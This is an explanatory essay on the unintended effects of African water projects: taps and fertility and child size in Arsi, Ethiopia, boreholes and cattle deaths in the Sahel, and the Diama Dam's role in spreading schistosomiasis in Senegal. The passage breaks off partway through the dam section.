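The researchers measured the children's size with Z-scores. A Z-score is the number of standard deviations between a child's weight or height and the median for children of the same age and sex in an international reference population. By convention, a child more than two standard deviations below the median is considered seriously malnourished if the measure is weight and seriously stunted if it is height. About 2% of the reference children are that small. In Arsi, a third of the children were below the threshold for weight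 and half were below it for height.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of taps | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Birth in a given month | odds ratio 3.78 | 1.4 to 10.3 |
| Death of a child under three in a given month | odds ratio 0.516 | 0.31 to 0.85 |
| Weight for age | −0.278 standard deviations | −0.50 to −0.06 |
| Height for age | −0.303 standard deviations | −0.60 to 0.00 |

The intervals were calculated from the p-values and test statistics that Gibson and Mace published. For a three-year-old, the differences are roughly 400 grams in weight and one centimetre in height. Since the children were shorter as well as lighter, "smaller" may describe them better than "thinner".

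The figure for births is easy to misread. Gibson and Mace let the effect of taps vary with the time since a woman's last birth. If they counted that time from zero, as their description implies, the odds ratio after *t* months is

3.78 × 0.924^*t* × 1.002^(*t*²).

The 3.78 therefore applies to the month of the previous birth, when no woman is about to have another baby. Two years later, when many women are, the formula gives about 1.8, so "nearly double" is a safer summary than "nearly four times". Because the published coefficients are rounded, the two-year figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 2.4.

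It also agrees with an earlier, preliminary paper by Gibson and Mace, *The Impact of a Labor-saving Technology on Fertility in Rural Ethiopia*, based on a survey of seven villages in 2000. They followed 366 newly married women and found that taps multiplied the monthly odds of a first birth by 1.87. But that effect depends heavily on the statistical adjustments. After 1996, the median time from marriage to first birth fell from 14.8 to 14.5 months in the tap villages and from 15.6 to 14.2 months in the others. The drop in the tap villages became statistically significant only when the researchers left out Debula Saapo, a village with repeated crop failures.

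### From lighter work to more births

Gibson and Mace had expected births to rise, a prediction they also set out in *Labor-Saving Technology and Fertility Increase in Rural Africa* (2002). They based it on life history theory, a branch of evolutionary biology. A body has limited energy to divide among growth, upkeep and reproduction, and natural selection favours whichever division leaves the most surviving descendants, even if another would leave the mother healthier. A woman who no longer carries 20 litres of water for hours has energy to spare, and her body may use it to conceive sooner. Fewer than 3% of rural women in the area had ever used contraception, so conceiving sooner would mean more births.

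Some steps in this argument have independent support. Polish farm women with the heaviest seasonal work had weaker ovarian function than others, although none of them was underfed or losing weight. In Arsi, women in tap villages were no heavier than women elsewhere, as expected if the energy they saved went into pregnancies. They also breastfed for about as long and reported about as much illness, so neither breastfeeding nor illness can explain the extra births. Women who carried all their water alone, without a donkey or relatives to help, had lower odds of a first birth (odds ratio 0.72), but this result was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

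None of this measures the energy directly. In a commentary on the study's findings, *Development Projects to Improve Maternal and Child Health*, Berhane (2006) called for more research on how saved time leads to more births. The scheme also came with a new road, built for the construction crews, which gave people easier access to markets, schools and clinics. Better food from a market could raise fertility too.

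More births are not a harm in themselves, and Gibson and Mace describe a culture that values large families, in which a first baby secures a wife's place in the household. But farmland was scarce. For *Rural to Urban Migration Is an Unforeseen Impact of Development Intervention* (2012), Gibson and Gurmu surveyed five villages in the area in 2009 and 2010. They found that the average woman had eight births, a quarter of children died before age five, and 87% of people aged 15 to 30 had no land. The share of women using modern contraception had risen from under 1% to 19% in ten years, and supplies were limited, so some women were evidently having more children than they wanted.

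### Were the smaller children worse off?

Children's average weight can fall without any child losing weight if more frail children survive, which is called a survivor effect. Suppose ten babies are born in a village without taps. Two are frail and die, and the other eight weigh 12 kilograms each at age three. With taps, the two frail children live and weigh 9 kilograms each at that age. The average falls from 12 to 11.4 kilograms, even though the other eight weigh the same as before.

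Competition between siblings would also lower the average, but by doing children real harm. If a family has food for three children and a fourth arrives, each child eats less and weighs less than they would have without the new baby.

Gibson and Mace think the survivor effect is more likely. They argue that if siblings were competing for food, children of all ages should be smaller in the tap villages. Only those under five were smaller, and they were the ones born since the taps arrived. Gibson and Mace suggest that mothers with more energy carry smaller babies to term and that more of these babies then survive. Their estimates also adjust for family size, which should remove much of the effect of having more siblings.

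However, the age pattern doesn't rule out competition for food, which could also have affected mainly the youngest children. Hunger harms growth most in the first two or three years of life, and a ten-year-old measured in 2003 had passed that stage before the taps came.

The extra survivors may also be too few to lower the average this much. Suppose a quarter of children die before the age of five without taps. If taps roughly halve the odds of death in each month, about 14% die with them, and the extra survivors make up 13% of the children alive. To lower the average by 0.278 standard deviations, they would have to be about 2.1 standard deviations lighter than the other children, who were already well below the international median. The gap would have to be even larger among young children, because 0.278 is an average over all children under 15 and the older ones hardly differed. Some frail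 babies are that light, but dirty water also kills babies of ordinary weight. The survivor effect probably explains part of the difference, and less food per child, or some other difference between the villages, explains the rest.

Public accounts of the research have tended to leave out the survivor effect. When Gibson presented her findings to British parliamentarians in 2018, the University of Bristol's *Clean water linked to rising birth rates in Africa* attributed the malnutrition to a booming population straining the villages' resources. The 2006 paper's abstract also attributes greater scarcity within households to the higher birth rate, but its discussion section favours the survivor effect, which could hold even if no surviving child was worse off.

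### Eight villages and no random assignment

The evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of women surveyed, because whole villages got taps and the comparison is really between a handful of places. Anything else that changed in the tap villages in the late 1990s could affect the result. The birth histories are stronger evidence than the children's weights, because they allow a comparison of the same village before and after it got taps. The weights come from a single round of measurement in four villages, with none from before the scheme, so one poor harvest could account for the difference. Berhane points out that children's weight in drought-prone areas varies a great deal with the season and the year, and the researchers measured the children in 2003, just after a national food emergency.

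According to Gibson and Gurmu, arbitrary administrative boundaries, not local demand, determined which villages got taps, so the taps are less likely to have gone to places where births were about to rise anyway. But the villages were not chosen at random, and the two groups differed from the start. In the 2000 survey, women in the villages that received taps had previously spent six hours on a dry-season trip for water, while women in the other villages spent between three and six.

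Berhane's other main worry is memory, because many women in a largely illiterate population do not report babies who died soon after birth. If women more often forgot babies who had died several years earlier, before the taps, both a birth and a death would be missing from the earlier period for each forgotten baby. This would exaggerate the rise in births and understate the fall in deaths.

The fall in deaths is the easiest of the Arsi findings to believe because it fits research elsewhere, although it is unusually large. *Impact on childhood mortality of interventions to improve drinking water*, which pools 35 studies of water, sanitation and hygiene projects, puts the average reduction in the odds of child death at 17%, with a 45% reduction in deaths from diarrhoea. A 17% reduction is within the confidence interval for Arsi. Stanford Engineering's *In sub-Saharan Africa, a shorter walk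 to water saves lives* describes an analysis of 26 African countries that linked shorter walks to water with better child survival.

### Leaving for the towns

Gibson and Gurmu argue that the taps later led young people to leave the villages. Among 1,912 people aged 15 to 30, access to a tap nearly tripled the odds of leaving for a town in any three-month season (odds ratio 2.92). The birth of a younger sibling doubled the odds, and the arrival of another adult, nearly always a new spouse, cut them by about three-quarters. In their view, the taps made families larger, and larger families had too little land to pass on.

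The raw migration rates offer little support for a tripling. About 17.5% of young adults in the three tap villages had migrated, compared with 16% in the two villages without taps, and the share ranged from 13% to 26% among the tap villages alone. Gibson and Gurmu's model also implies that the effect shrinks by about 3% each season after the age of 15 and disappears by the early or mid-twenties, although they describe it as growing with age. The published model has no term for the calendar year. Migration was rising generally as roads improved and mobile phones arrived, so the estimated effect of the taps could include some of that rise.

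It is also unclear whether the young people who left were worse off. Three-quarters of them left to attend high school, which the villages did not have. Households with more land were more likely to send someone, which suggests that some families were pursuing an opportunity and not just escaping a shortage. But the average migrant stayed away for less than a year, and those who had gone to study gained only one school grade.

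Gibson and Lawson (2011), in *“Modernization” increases parental investment and sibling resource competition*, found that parents in the tap villages invested more in education than parents in neighbouring villages, but that a child's chance of going to school depended more on his or her place in the family. Vaccination rates were no higher. Gibson and Lawson suggest that parents invest more in each child when fewer children die, and they expected birth rates in the tap villages to fall eventually.

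### Water, births and growth elsewhere

A similar fall has happened in a Maya farming community in Mexico. In *Effects of family planning on fertility behaviour across the demographic transition*, Kramer, Hackman and colleagues (2021) agree that water pumps, farm machines and richer food can ease the physical limits on fertility, and note that births have risen in many small-scale societies in the first stages of market development. But the Maya women's families eventually shrank. Women who had finished having children before a paved road reached the community in the early 2000s had an average of 6.8 children. The next group had 5.9, and the one after that had 3.0. The last figure comes from only 22 women, and the road brought wage work, schooling and hospital sterilisation at the same time, so it is weak evidence about the effect of pumps alone. Still, the decline suggests that a rise in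 births like the one in Arsi may be temporary.

Other evidence on births is mixed. Gibson and Mace cite an earlier study of a Maya village where women began having children younger after labour-saving machines arrived, but did not space later births more closely. In Arsi, by contrast, the age at marriage rose by more than a year in the tap villages. Simple correlations can even link longer walks for water with more births, because the women who make them are often poor and rural and tend to have many children.

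The fall in child deaths probably did not cause the extra births. When a baby dies, the mother stops breastfeeding and can conceive again sooner, so better survival should lengthen the gap between births. *The impact of life-saving interventions on fertility* (Roodman, 2020) concludes that the longer-run effect of saving lives on births varies from place to place, and that saving one life rarely prevents more than one birth. A project that saves children's lives can therefore increase the population, and one that also makes conception easier would increase it faster.

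The finding about children's size has less support from other places. Headey and Palloni (2019) report in *Water, Sanitation, and Child Health* that experiments with water and sanitation have had weak and varying effects on child nutrition, while observational studies have linked better access to less stunting. In *Beyond boiling*, Li and Xiao found that children in rural China whose mothers had treated tap water during pregnancy were 0.3 standard deviations taller, a difference about as large as the one in Arsi but in the opposite direction. However, China restricted births and had far fewer infant deaths, so larger families and the survival of frail infants would not have lowered the average much.

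### What a planner would have learned from average weight

If the managers of the Hitosa scheme had tracked the average weight of young children, they would have seen lower figures in the villages with taps and might have concluded that the taps were making children go hungry. If siblings really were competing for food, this would have been a useful warning, and the managers could have supplied food aid or contraceptives. To the extent that the taps were keeping frail infants alive, it would have been a false alarm. A manager rewarded for raising the average would then have had a misspecified goal, because the average would also have recovered if the taps had broken and those infants had died.

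The managers could have avoided this by counting from birth, so that children who die stay in the calculation. In a village without taps, 75 of 100 newborns might be alive at five, 50 of them at a normal weight. If taps raised the number alive to 86 and 50 still had a normal weight, the share of living children with a normal weight would fall from 67% to 58%, with no sign that any child was worse off. If only 45 had a normal weight, better survival could not explain the drop from 50, and at least five children would be thinner than they would have been without taps.

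## Deep wells in the Sahel: more water than pasture

In Arsi, taps may have helped families outgrow their farmland. In the Sahel, the dry belt along the southern edge of the Sahara, deep wells similarly helped cattle herds outgrow their pasture. Colonial and then independent governments assumed that the region's main problem was a shortage of water, so they drilled boreholes and fitted them with pumps that supplied water all year. When the rains failed repeatedly between 1968 and 1973, cattle starved near the wells even though they had plenty to drink.

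### How ponds kept the herds moving

Most of the Sahel gets 200 to 600 millimetres of rain a year, nearly all of it between June and October. *Water and Inappropriate Technology* (Glantz, 1976) describes how herders followed the water. In the rainy season their cattle drank from ponds. When the ponds dried up, the herders moved to places where groundwater lay 4 to 10 metres down, and later to rivers or deep wells. According to *Des nappes à tous les étages* (Bernus, 2004), herders in Niger dug some wells as deep as 100 metres. Hauling water from that depth is slow, so few animals could depend on each well.

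When a pond dried up, the cattle had to leave, and the grass around it could recover. Glantz calls this de facto rotational grazing. Water usually ran out before the pasture did, so nobody had to count animals or enforce a rule. The supply of dry-season water also limited how many cattle people could keep.

A borehole with a motor pump let cattle stay all year on pasture that they had previously grazed only in the wet season. The authorities installed a network of deep wells in the Ferlo, a sandy region of northern Senegal, in the 1950s. Livestock numbers then rose fivefold and 87% of the cattle more or less stopped migrating, according to *Long-term degradation of Sahelian rangeland detected by 27 years of field study* (Miehe, Kluge and colleagues, 2010).

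Herds grew partly because of the wells, but also because vets were controlling cattle diseases and the fifteen years before 1968 were unusually wet. Farmers used those wet years to plant crops further north, which pushed herders onto poorer land at the edge of the desert.

### A herd with two limits

The limiting factor is the scarcest input, which sets how large a herd can grow. If cattle need only water and pasture, then

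largest herd = the lesser of (cattle the water can support, cattle the pasture can support).

A hypothetical district has ponds and hand-dug wells that can water 1,000 cattle. Its grass can feed 3,000 cattle through an eight-month dry season after good rains, but only 1,500 after poor ones. A new borehole then raises the water limit to 5,000 cattle.

| | Water for | Pasture for | Largest herd |
|---|---|---|---|
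| Before the borehole, wet year | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Before the borehole, dry year | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| After the borehole, wet year | 5,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| After the borehole, dry year | 5,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |

Before the borehole is drilled, no cattle die in the dry year, because the water shortage has kept the herd small enough for the pasture. Afterwards, the herd grows to 3,000 over several wet years, and a single dry year leaves enough food for only half the herd.

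By this formula the district has 1,500 cattle after the drought, instead of the 1,000 it used to have. This may make the borehole look better than it is, because the formula assumes that the surplus cattle disappear on the first day of the dry season. In reality they go on eating. Grass that would last 1,500 cattle for eight months lasts 3,000 cattle for four, leaving nothing for any of them until the rains. Unless the herders quickly sell half the herd or take it elsewhere, they could lose nearly all their cattle.

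A worse drought, with pasture for only 800 cattle, would also have killed 200 of the original 1,000, so a small herd is not completely safe. But a larger herd has less spare pasture. Toulmin (1985) similarly reports of real herds, in *Livestock losses and post-drought rehabilitation in sub-Saharan Africa*, that a 25% drop in rainfall causes heavier losses where livestock already number as many as the pasture can feed in a good year. The psychologist Dietrich Dörner later built a simulation of herders in this region, where players can run into a similar problem.

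Herders had good reasons to let their herds grow, since cattle gave them milk, income and insurance. Glantz quotes a Fulani herder who had owned 100 cattle, lost 50 in the drought, and said that next time he would have 200. Glantz replies that the land will feed no more cattle next time, so the man will still end up with 50 and will have lost 150. That is right if every herder doubles his herd, but a herder who does so alone may well end up with more surviving cattle and leave his neighbours with fewer.

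### What the drought killed

Nobody seems to have had a reliable count of the people and animals that died. Glantz reports that up to 40% of the Sahel's 25 million cattle died, along with at least 100,000 people. In the same paper, he cites an April 1973 estimate that up to half the cattle had died, though herders had sold some of these or moved them away. The Economist's *Aid groups fiddle while desert burns*, reprinted in a New Zealand newspaper in 1983, put the toll at 200,000 people and three million animals.

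In 1974 a mission from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the Swedish aid agency SIDA suggested that lack of forage had killed far more livestock in 1973 than lack of drinking water. This supports the idea that pasture had become the limiting factor, but it doesn't show how many cattle would have died without the wells, since a drought destroys pasture anyway.

Glantz also writes that vegetation disappeared up to 20 to 30 kilometres from the wells. The sentence cites only a 1966 study of East African grassland, so it is unclear who measured the distance in the Sahel, or how. The figure is plausible for the end of a dry season, because cattle in the region walk 20 to 25 kilometres from water to find grass, but we can't infer from this whether the ground stayed bare after the rains returned.

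### The Christine borehole

The fullest account of a single well comes from Upper Volta, now Burkina Faso. Drillers found water near Tin Arkachen, on the edge of a large dune field called the Séno Mango, and named the borehole Christine. *Pastoralisme, vie sauvage et protection au Sahel* (Benoit, 1984) reproduces the notes of Benoit's colleague Henri Barral, who had helped start the search for water there and recorded the herds as they arrived.

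Engineers wanted to test the pump in 1972, and it seemed a waste not to let cattle drink the water. They began pumping on 1 April. By 20 April there were 9,737 cattle, and by early June there were 14,000 to 15,000. On 10 June it rained, the engineers stopped the pump, and nearly everyone left within 24 hours to sow their fields.

Barral estimated that the cattle had eaten all the grass on 5,000 hectares and half of it on another 8,500. Even so, a pasture specialist's figures implied that the land could carry twice as many animals. Some herders were delighted and told Barral he had given them the rainy season in the middle of the dry one. Barral and the engineer expected to see magnificent cattle at market in the autumn.

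But hardly any more rain fell. In October the ground around the borehole looked just as it had on the day the pumping stopped, with a few dried-up shoots. The nearest grass was 10 to 20 kilometres away, and it was old and probably had little food value. The specialist's figures for how many cattle the land could carry were useless for the following year, because they depended on the grass growing back.

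In 1973 the authorities reopened the borehole because of the drought. Barral objected that a second year of pumping would be a disaster. Herds fleeing south from Mali stopped there for the water and were then too weak to walk to the remaining grass. About 10,000 animals are said to have died.

Many cattle also died far from the borehole. People who used the neighbouring ponds and wells owned about 22,700 cattle at the start of 1972 and 13,200 in 1974. Most had taken their herds south, where the cattle could not recognise suitable grasses and losses were heaviest. At one water point, In Guitane, a little rain had produced some thin pasture, and almost no cattle died. One herder told Benoit that cattle had died that year wherever they went.

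Benoit still blames the borehole for some of the wider losses. The cattle ate grass in 1972 that local herders would normally have saved for a bad year, and the arrival of the Malian herds in 1973 helped drive the local herds away. His argument is convincing for the land near Christine, but it cannot explain deaths across six countries.

### Could anyone have regulated the wells?

Glantz argues that the wells could have had little effect on the land if governments had opened and closed them according to the state of the pasture, or used them to spread the herds more evenly.

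Planning was poor from the start. The agronomist René Dumont had complained by 1969 that governments chose well sites before anyone had mapped the pastures. Separate departments dealt with water, animal health, farming and marketing. None of them had to consider the pasture, the herds and the wells together, so a driller could do his job perfectly without considering what the extra cattle would eat.

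Regulation was possible at Christine but hard to maintain. In 1972 the pump ran for only 71 days, and closing it dispersed the herds at once. A rule based on pasture would have kept it shut in 1973, when herders most needed water and officials were under the most pressure to supply it. Keeping a pump closed beside thirsty cattle looks cruel, while the starvation that follows from opening it comes weeks later.

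In 1979 and 1980, most herders who wanted the Christine borehole reopened asked for strict conditions. They wanted it to run for only a month or six weeks at the end of the dry season, and to keep out herders from Mali. Barral also favoured a short season, with no pumping after a year without rain. Benoit doubted that anyone could enforce such conditions and advised the government to leave the borehole closed.

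Limiting the number of cattle is not an easy alternative. In the Ferlo, a Senegalese and German project fenced off six paddocks in 1981 and kept a fixed, moderate number of animals in each. In the worst droughts the paddocks could not feed even that many, and the managers had to move the animals or buy fodder. The project gave up fixed numbers after the drought of 1990 to 1992.

### Herders who wanted the pumps off

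A deep well also changed who could use the land. Where water is scarce, people who control a well can control the pasture around it. A government borehole is open to strangers, who may graze the pasture bare and then go home. In Niger, some Tuareg and Arab herders dug their own wells so they would not depend on government pumping stations crowded with other people's herds.

Bororo and Tuareg herders in Niger petitioned the government to turn off pumps and build no more wells, according to The Economist's summary of a report by the International Institute for Environment and Development. They complained that the wells had encouraged other groups to move onto their traditional pastures, which were then overgrazed. Yet a tenth of the aid sent to the Sahel after the drought went to water projects other than irrigation, mainly wells.

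At Christine, Barral tried to prevent fights by building three drinking troughs 200 metres apart. He assigned one to the Djelgobé, a Fulani group, and another to the main Tamasheq-speaking groups (the Tuareg and the people they had once held as slaves). He gave the middle one to people he hoped would act as a buffer. He recorded almost no incidents, although a herder later told Benoit that people were always hitting each other at the troughs.

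The Djelgobé came reluctantly in 1972, and some claimed the water was bad for cattle. Barral thought their real objection was to sharing the pasture. Benoit believed many people brought their cattle mainly because they feared others would get to the grass first. He also thought careless herders had an unfair advantage. A herder who has already ruined his own pasture has nothing to lose by moving to a new borehole, while one who has saved his grass must either leave or watch the newcomers' cattle eat it.

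The herders disagreed about the borehole. One Djelgobé man said that those who arrived in good time had milk until the rains, and that only latecomers lost cattle. Some old people with nobody to take their herds to distant pasture wanted the borehole as an emergency supply. But a herder who opposed it told Benoit that water was useless without grass, and that his people lacked pasture. The FAO and SIDA mission made the same diagnosis.

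### Did the cattle ruin the land?

In the 1970s many scientists thought that overgrazing was turning the Sahel into desert. Breman and de Wit questioned part of this view in *Science* in 1983. They and other researchers working in Mali concluded that where more than about 300 millimetres of rain falls in a year, a shortage of soil nutrients may limit plant growth. Poor grass in such places therefore doesn't prove that there are too many cattle. Cattle may still be partly to blame, however, because heavy grazing can remove nutrients from the soil.

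From the late 1980s other ecologists went further, arguing that where rainfall is very erratic, drought kills livestock before they become numerous enough to do lasting damage. This theory depends on herds shrinking when grass becomes scarce. Miehe and colleagues point out that this happens less and less in the Ferlo, where livestock are present all year and herders buy in fodder.

Their own study is one of the few long enough to test the theory. From 1981 to 2007 they measured plant growth on 24 one-hectare plots near the deep well at Widou Thiengoly. Five plots were on common pasture, 14 were in the project's paddocks and five were fenced off from all livestock. To separate the effect of grazing from that of the weather, they divided each year's plant growth by that year's effective rainfall, the rain that plants could use.

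Until 1995, large swings in rainfall largely hid any effect of grazing. From 1996, when rainfall was steadier, the grazed plots produced significantly less per millimetre of rain than the fenced ones. The decline over the whole 27 years was small, and on the common pasture it fell just short of statistical significance. The mix of plants changed more clearly. Grasses of low food value spread on the common pasture, while good forage plants increased inside the fences, which shows that the damage was reversible.

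These results are evidence against heavy grazing rather than against the well. All the plots were within a few kilometres of the same well, so the study cannot show what would have happened to the land without it. The researchers also did not find that plants grew better further from the well, although a study in Mali had found this.

Rasmussen, Brandt and colleagues (2018), in *Does grazing cause land degradation?*, used satellite images of the same region and found that land in the north-western Ferlo was generally greener near wells and herders' camps than further away. Most of the land near wells also became greener between 2000 and 2016, which seems to be the opposite of desert spreading from them. They conclude that grazing moves plant production around the landscape without necessarily reducing the total. A likely reason is that cattle eat grass over a wide area and leave much of their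 dung where they drink and rest.

The two studies can both be right. A satellite measures how green the land is, but tough, unpalatable grass can look as green as good pasture. Miehe and colleagues add that the damage they found may be too slight or too local for satellites to detect. Also, Rasmussen and colleagues looked at wet-season trends, whereas cattle starve at the end of the dry season, when a pasture that was green in September may be bare.

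Bare ground is also an unreliable sign of degradation, because it depends so much on recent rain. *Pathways of degradation in rangelands in Northern Tanzania* (2023) warns that even degrading land may turn green after heavy rain, and that invasive or toxic plants can make it look as if it has recovered. Rasmussen (1999) argues that "land degradation" is an inherently normative idea, so people with different interests will interpret the same change differently. A herder who needs grass for cows may see decline where a scientist measuring total plant growth sees none.

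### The evidence up to 2026

Vegetation in much of the Sahel recovered as the rains improved after the droughts of the 1970s and 1980s. *Changes in vegetation-water response in the Sahel-Sudan during recent decades* (2024) found that plant growth also became less sensitive to variations in water. Sensitivity rose again after 2000, but not to its 1980s level. This broad recovery makes it unlikely that wells had permanently turned the region into desert, although some places may have suffered lasting damage. At Christine, two of the best forage plants were still missing within 5 to 8 kilometres of the borehole around 1980, seven years after it closed.

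Researchers still commonly name overgrazing as a cause of degradation in the Sahel. *Seasonal effects of farmer‐managed livestock grazing exclusions on bird communities* (2025), a study in Burkina Faso, lists it in its introduction alongside climate change, expanding farmland and firewood cutting. Fewer studies test this directly, and *Seasonality and Grazing Exclusions Shape Bird Community Dynamics in West African Drylands* (2026) reports that there is still little evidence from fenced-off land in the Sahel compared with other dry regions, such as northern China. Both studies examine birds on land closed to livestock, so neither tests the effect of deep wells.

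The best-supported claim is therefore about cattle, not deserts. Permanent water allowed large herds to gather on pasture that could not feed them through a drought, and many cattle died of hunger. The evidence that herders lost control of their pastures is also credible, though it comes from testimony rather than surveys. Nobody has shown what share of the cattle deaths between 1968 and 1973 the wells caused.

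In some places water may really be the limiting factor. Most natural water points in the Sahel are still temporary, according to CILSS, the region's intergovernmental committee on drought. In *Améliorer l’accès à l’eau potable et réduire les risques de conflits*, from Luxembourg's aid agency LuxDev, the local head of water services in Filingué, a department of Niger, says that pasture is plentiful and water is the main worry. The whole department had only three pumping stations for herders before LuxDev started work there. He may well be right, but a planner would still need to know how much grass is left in a dry year and who already relies on it. Officials in Upper Volta thought the Séno Mango was empty and unused, but the neighbouring herders relied on it as a reserve for bad years.

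## The Diama Dam in Senegal: fresh water for farming and the spread of schistosomiasis

The drought that starved the Sahel's cattle also led Mali, Mauritania and Senegal to create a joint authority for the Senegal River in 1972, known by its French initials as the OMVS. The OMVS built two dams. The Diama Dam, completed near the river's mouth in 1986, keeps seawater out of the river. The Manantali Dam, completed in 1988 more than 1,000 kilometres upstream in Mali, stores the rainy-season flood and releases it gradually. Farmers along the lower river could then irrigate all year. But the calm fresh water suited a snail that carries a parasitic worm, and within a few years most people in some riverside villages were infected.

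### What the dams achieved

Before the dams, the river flooded between July and September and then shrank. When it stopped flowing, seawater moved as much as 250 kilometres inland and made the water too salty for many crops. *Senegal River Basin Health Master Plan Study* (Diop and Jobin, 1994), which USAID commissioned for the OMVS, reports that the Diama Dam ended this yearly intrusion. Duff, Faerron Guzmán and colleagues (2020), in *Dams and Disease*, report that irrigated land grew more than 24-fold. They interviewed a farmer whose family had lost its original fields to the reservoir but could now grow crops in the dry season. He thought the dam had done the family more good than harm.

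The OMVS's wider plan was to irrigate 375,000 hectares, generate 800 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year and keep the river deep enough for boats. By 1994 irrigation was far behind schedule, rice fields yielded only about two tonnes per hectare, and nobody had installed the turbines. The natural flood had watered about 400,000 hectares in an average year, and the dams replaced it with much smaller artificial floods. Diop and Jobin found that children were as malnourished as before and that most farmers growing irrigated rice were in debt. However, *The Behavioral Determinants of Intestinal Schistosomiasis Transmission* (Sow, 2009) cites a study from the middle valley that found better nutrition in irrigated areas, so the results may have varied from place to place.

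### From people to snails and back

Schistosomiasis, also called bilharzia, has two forms in this region. The intestinal form causes bloody diarrhoea and, in heavy infections, damages the liver. The urinary form causes blood in the urine and can lead to bladder cancer. A different species of worm causes each form, and each worm needs particular snails. Along the Senegal River, only one snail species, *Biomphalaria pfeifferi*, carries the intestinal worm, while several species of the genus *Bulinus* carry the urinary one.

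Sow describes the life cycle of the intestinal worm:

1. An infected person passes eggs in their faeces. If the eggs reach fresh water, they hatch into larvae, which have about 8 to 12 hours to find a snail.
2. Inside the snail, each larva multiplies for three to five weeks and gives rise to thousands of larvae of a second kind. The snail releases about 500 of these a day.
3. The new larvae swim for up to 48 hours and can burrow through the healthy skin of anyone in the water.
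4. In the human body they mature, pair up and settle in the veins around the intestine. Each pair lays 100 to 300 eggs a day, and the worms live for three to eight years on average. Eggs that lodge in the liver and other organs cause the most serious damage.

People usually catch the worm while bathing, washing clothes or fetching water, and rarely by drinking, so a safe tap prevents infection only if it also keeps them out of the canal. Because the larvae multiply inside snails, a small amount of faeces can make a washing place dangerous for a whole village if enough snails that can host them live there.

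### How the dam helped the snails

The snail *Biomphalaria pfeifferi* used to be rare in the lower valley. Sturrock, Diaw and colleagues report in *Seasonality in the transmission of schistosomiasis* that a 1983 survey found only two small, isolated colonies. The snail cannot live in salty water and tolerates drought only moderately well. It survived in a few stable places around the Lac de Guiers, a lake south of the river town of Richard-Toll.

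The Diama Dam removed the salt from the water, which also changed from acidic to alkaline. *Schistosomiasis in the Senegal River Basin* (1997) describes both changes as good for the snails' growth and fertility.

Together the two dams also kept the water level steady. *Prevalence and distribution of schistosomiasis in human, livestock, and snail populations* reports that permanent water near the dam lets transmission of the parasite continue throughout the year, while in the Ferlo, the herding region to the south, ponds disappear in the dry season, which interrupts transmission. This seasonal drying also once protected the Ferlo's pasture.

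Salt had also kept down water plants. Without it, plants spread along the edges of the reservoir and sheltered snails from waves and predators. Diop and Jobin's team found no *Biomphalaria pfeifferi* at six places further upstream, where the river still flowed in its old channel and few plants grew at the edges.

Irrigation canals added more snail habitat. The sugar estates at Richard-Toll alone had 900 kilometres of channels, and many townspeople had no other reliable source of water for washing and cooking.

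The dam may also have removed an animal that ate the snails. The river prawn *Macrobrachium vollenhovenii* lives in fresh water, but the females have to reach the brackish estuary to breed, and the dam blocks their way. *Nearly 400 million people are at higher risk of schistosomiasis* presents this as a hypothesis that has received less attention than the others. Losing the prawns could have let the snail *Biomphalaria pfeifferi* become more numerous once it arrived in the lower river. The prawns probably weren't what had kept it out before, since salt and drought are enough to explain its absence.

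### The outbreak at Richard-Toll

Doctors found the first case of intestinal schistosomiasis at Richard-Toll in 1988, a year and a half after the dam began operating. *Outbreak of intestinal schistosomiasis in the Senegal River Basin* (Talla, Kongs and colleagues, 1990) compiles the results of 3,926 stool tests from 1988 and 1989. Almost half were positive, and the proportion rose very quickly.

| Place | Date | Positive for the intestinal form | Source |
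|---|---|---|---|
| Richard-Toll | 1988 | 1.9% | Talla and colleagues |
| Richard-Toll | last quarter of 1989 | 71.5% | Talla and colleagues |
| Richard-Toll and surroundings | 1990 | 60% | Sow |
| Ndombo, a village near Richard-Toll | 1993 | nearly 100% | Diop and Jobin |
| Mbane, on the Lac de Guiers (schoolchildren) | 1994 | 82% | Diop and Jobin |
| Dagana, upstream (schoolchildren) | 1994 | 47% | Diop and Jobin |
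| Rosso, Mauritania (schoolchildren) | 1994 | 32% | Diop and Jobin |

The 1988 and 1989 figures may exaggerate the speed of the rise if doctors tested more people with symptoms as word of the disease spread. But the later surveys clearly show how common the disease became. Researchers had never recorded such heavy infections anywhere.

The urinary form spread too. Before the dam, it had infected an average of 10.4% of people in villages on higher ground away from the river, according to *Urogenital schistosomiasis in three different water access in the Senegal river basin*. *Preliminary study of urinary schistosomiasis in a village* (Verlé, Stelma and colleagues) found it in 87% of people in Mbodiene, a badly affected village in the delta, three years after the first reported cases.

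The movement of people helped the worm spread as much as the movement of snails did. Richard-Toll's population grew at least fivefold, to around 50,000 by 1990, as workers came to the sugar estates and related industries, some of them already infected. The town did not build enough water supplies or sanitation for the larger population, and Sturrock and colleagues saw human faeces at almost every place where people used the water.

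Unusual bathing habits do not seem to explain why the infections were so heavy. Sow and colleagues observed one village for 175 days and recorded more than 120,000 water contacts by 1,651 people. The villagers spent no more time in the water than people elsewhere in Africa, and the groups with the most contact did not have the heaviest infections. The villagers may still have been heavily exposed, because an hour in water full of larvae is far more dangerous than an hour in water with few.

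### Malaria and diarrhoea in four districts

Dams can spread other diseases, and planners had worried most about malaria. Sow and three colleagues looked for such effects in clinic records from four districts for 1982 to 1996, in a study first published in 2002. Three of the districts, Richard-Toll, Dagana and Podor, are upstream of the dam. The fourth, St Louis, served as a comparison because it is downstream, where the water stayed salty.

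The number of patients was bound to rise because the population was growing and new clinics were opening. The researchers therefore estimated the general trend from respiratory disease, which they thought the dam was unlikely to affect. If cases of another disease rose faster, the dam might be responsible.

Intestinal schistosomiasis stood out clearly by this test. It was absent from the records until 1988, but by 1996 about 55,000 patients in Richard-Toll and Dagana had sought treatment for it. All the cases in St Louis came from elsewhere. Podor had none, probably because the snail had not reached it.

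Malaria, diarrhoea and dysentery rose no faster than respiratory disease. Urinary schistosomiasis began to rise faster than respiratory disease only in about 1994, when a health campaign and cheaper drugs were encouraging more people to seek treatment.

The finding on malaria is weaker than it sounds, because the general trend was so steep. The researchers fitted the line

log₁₀(respiratory cases) = *a* + *b* × (year − 1982).

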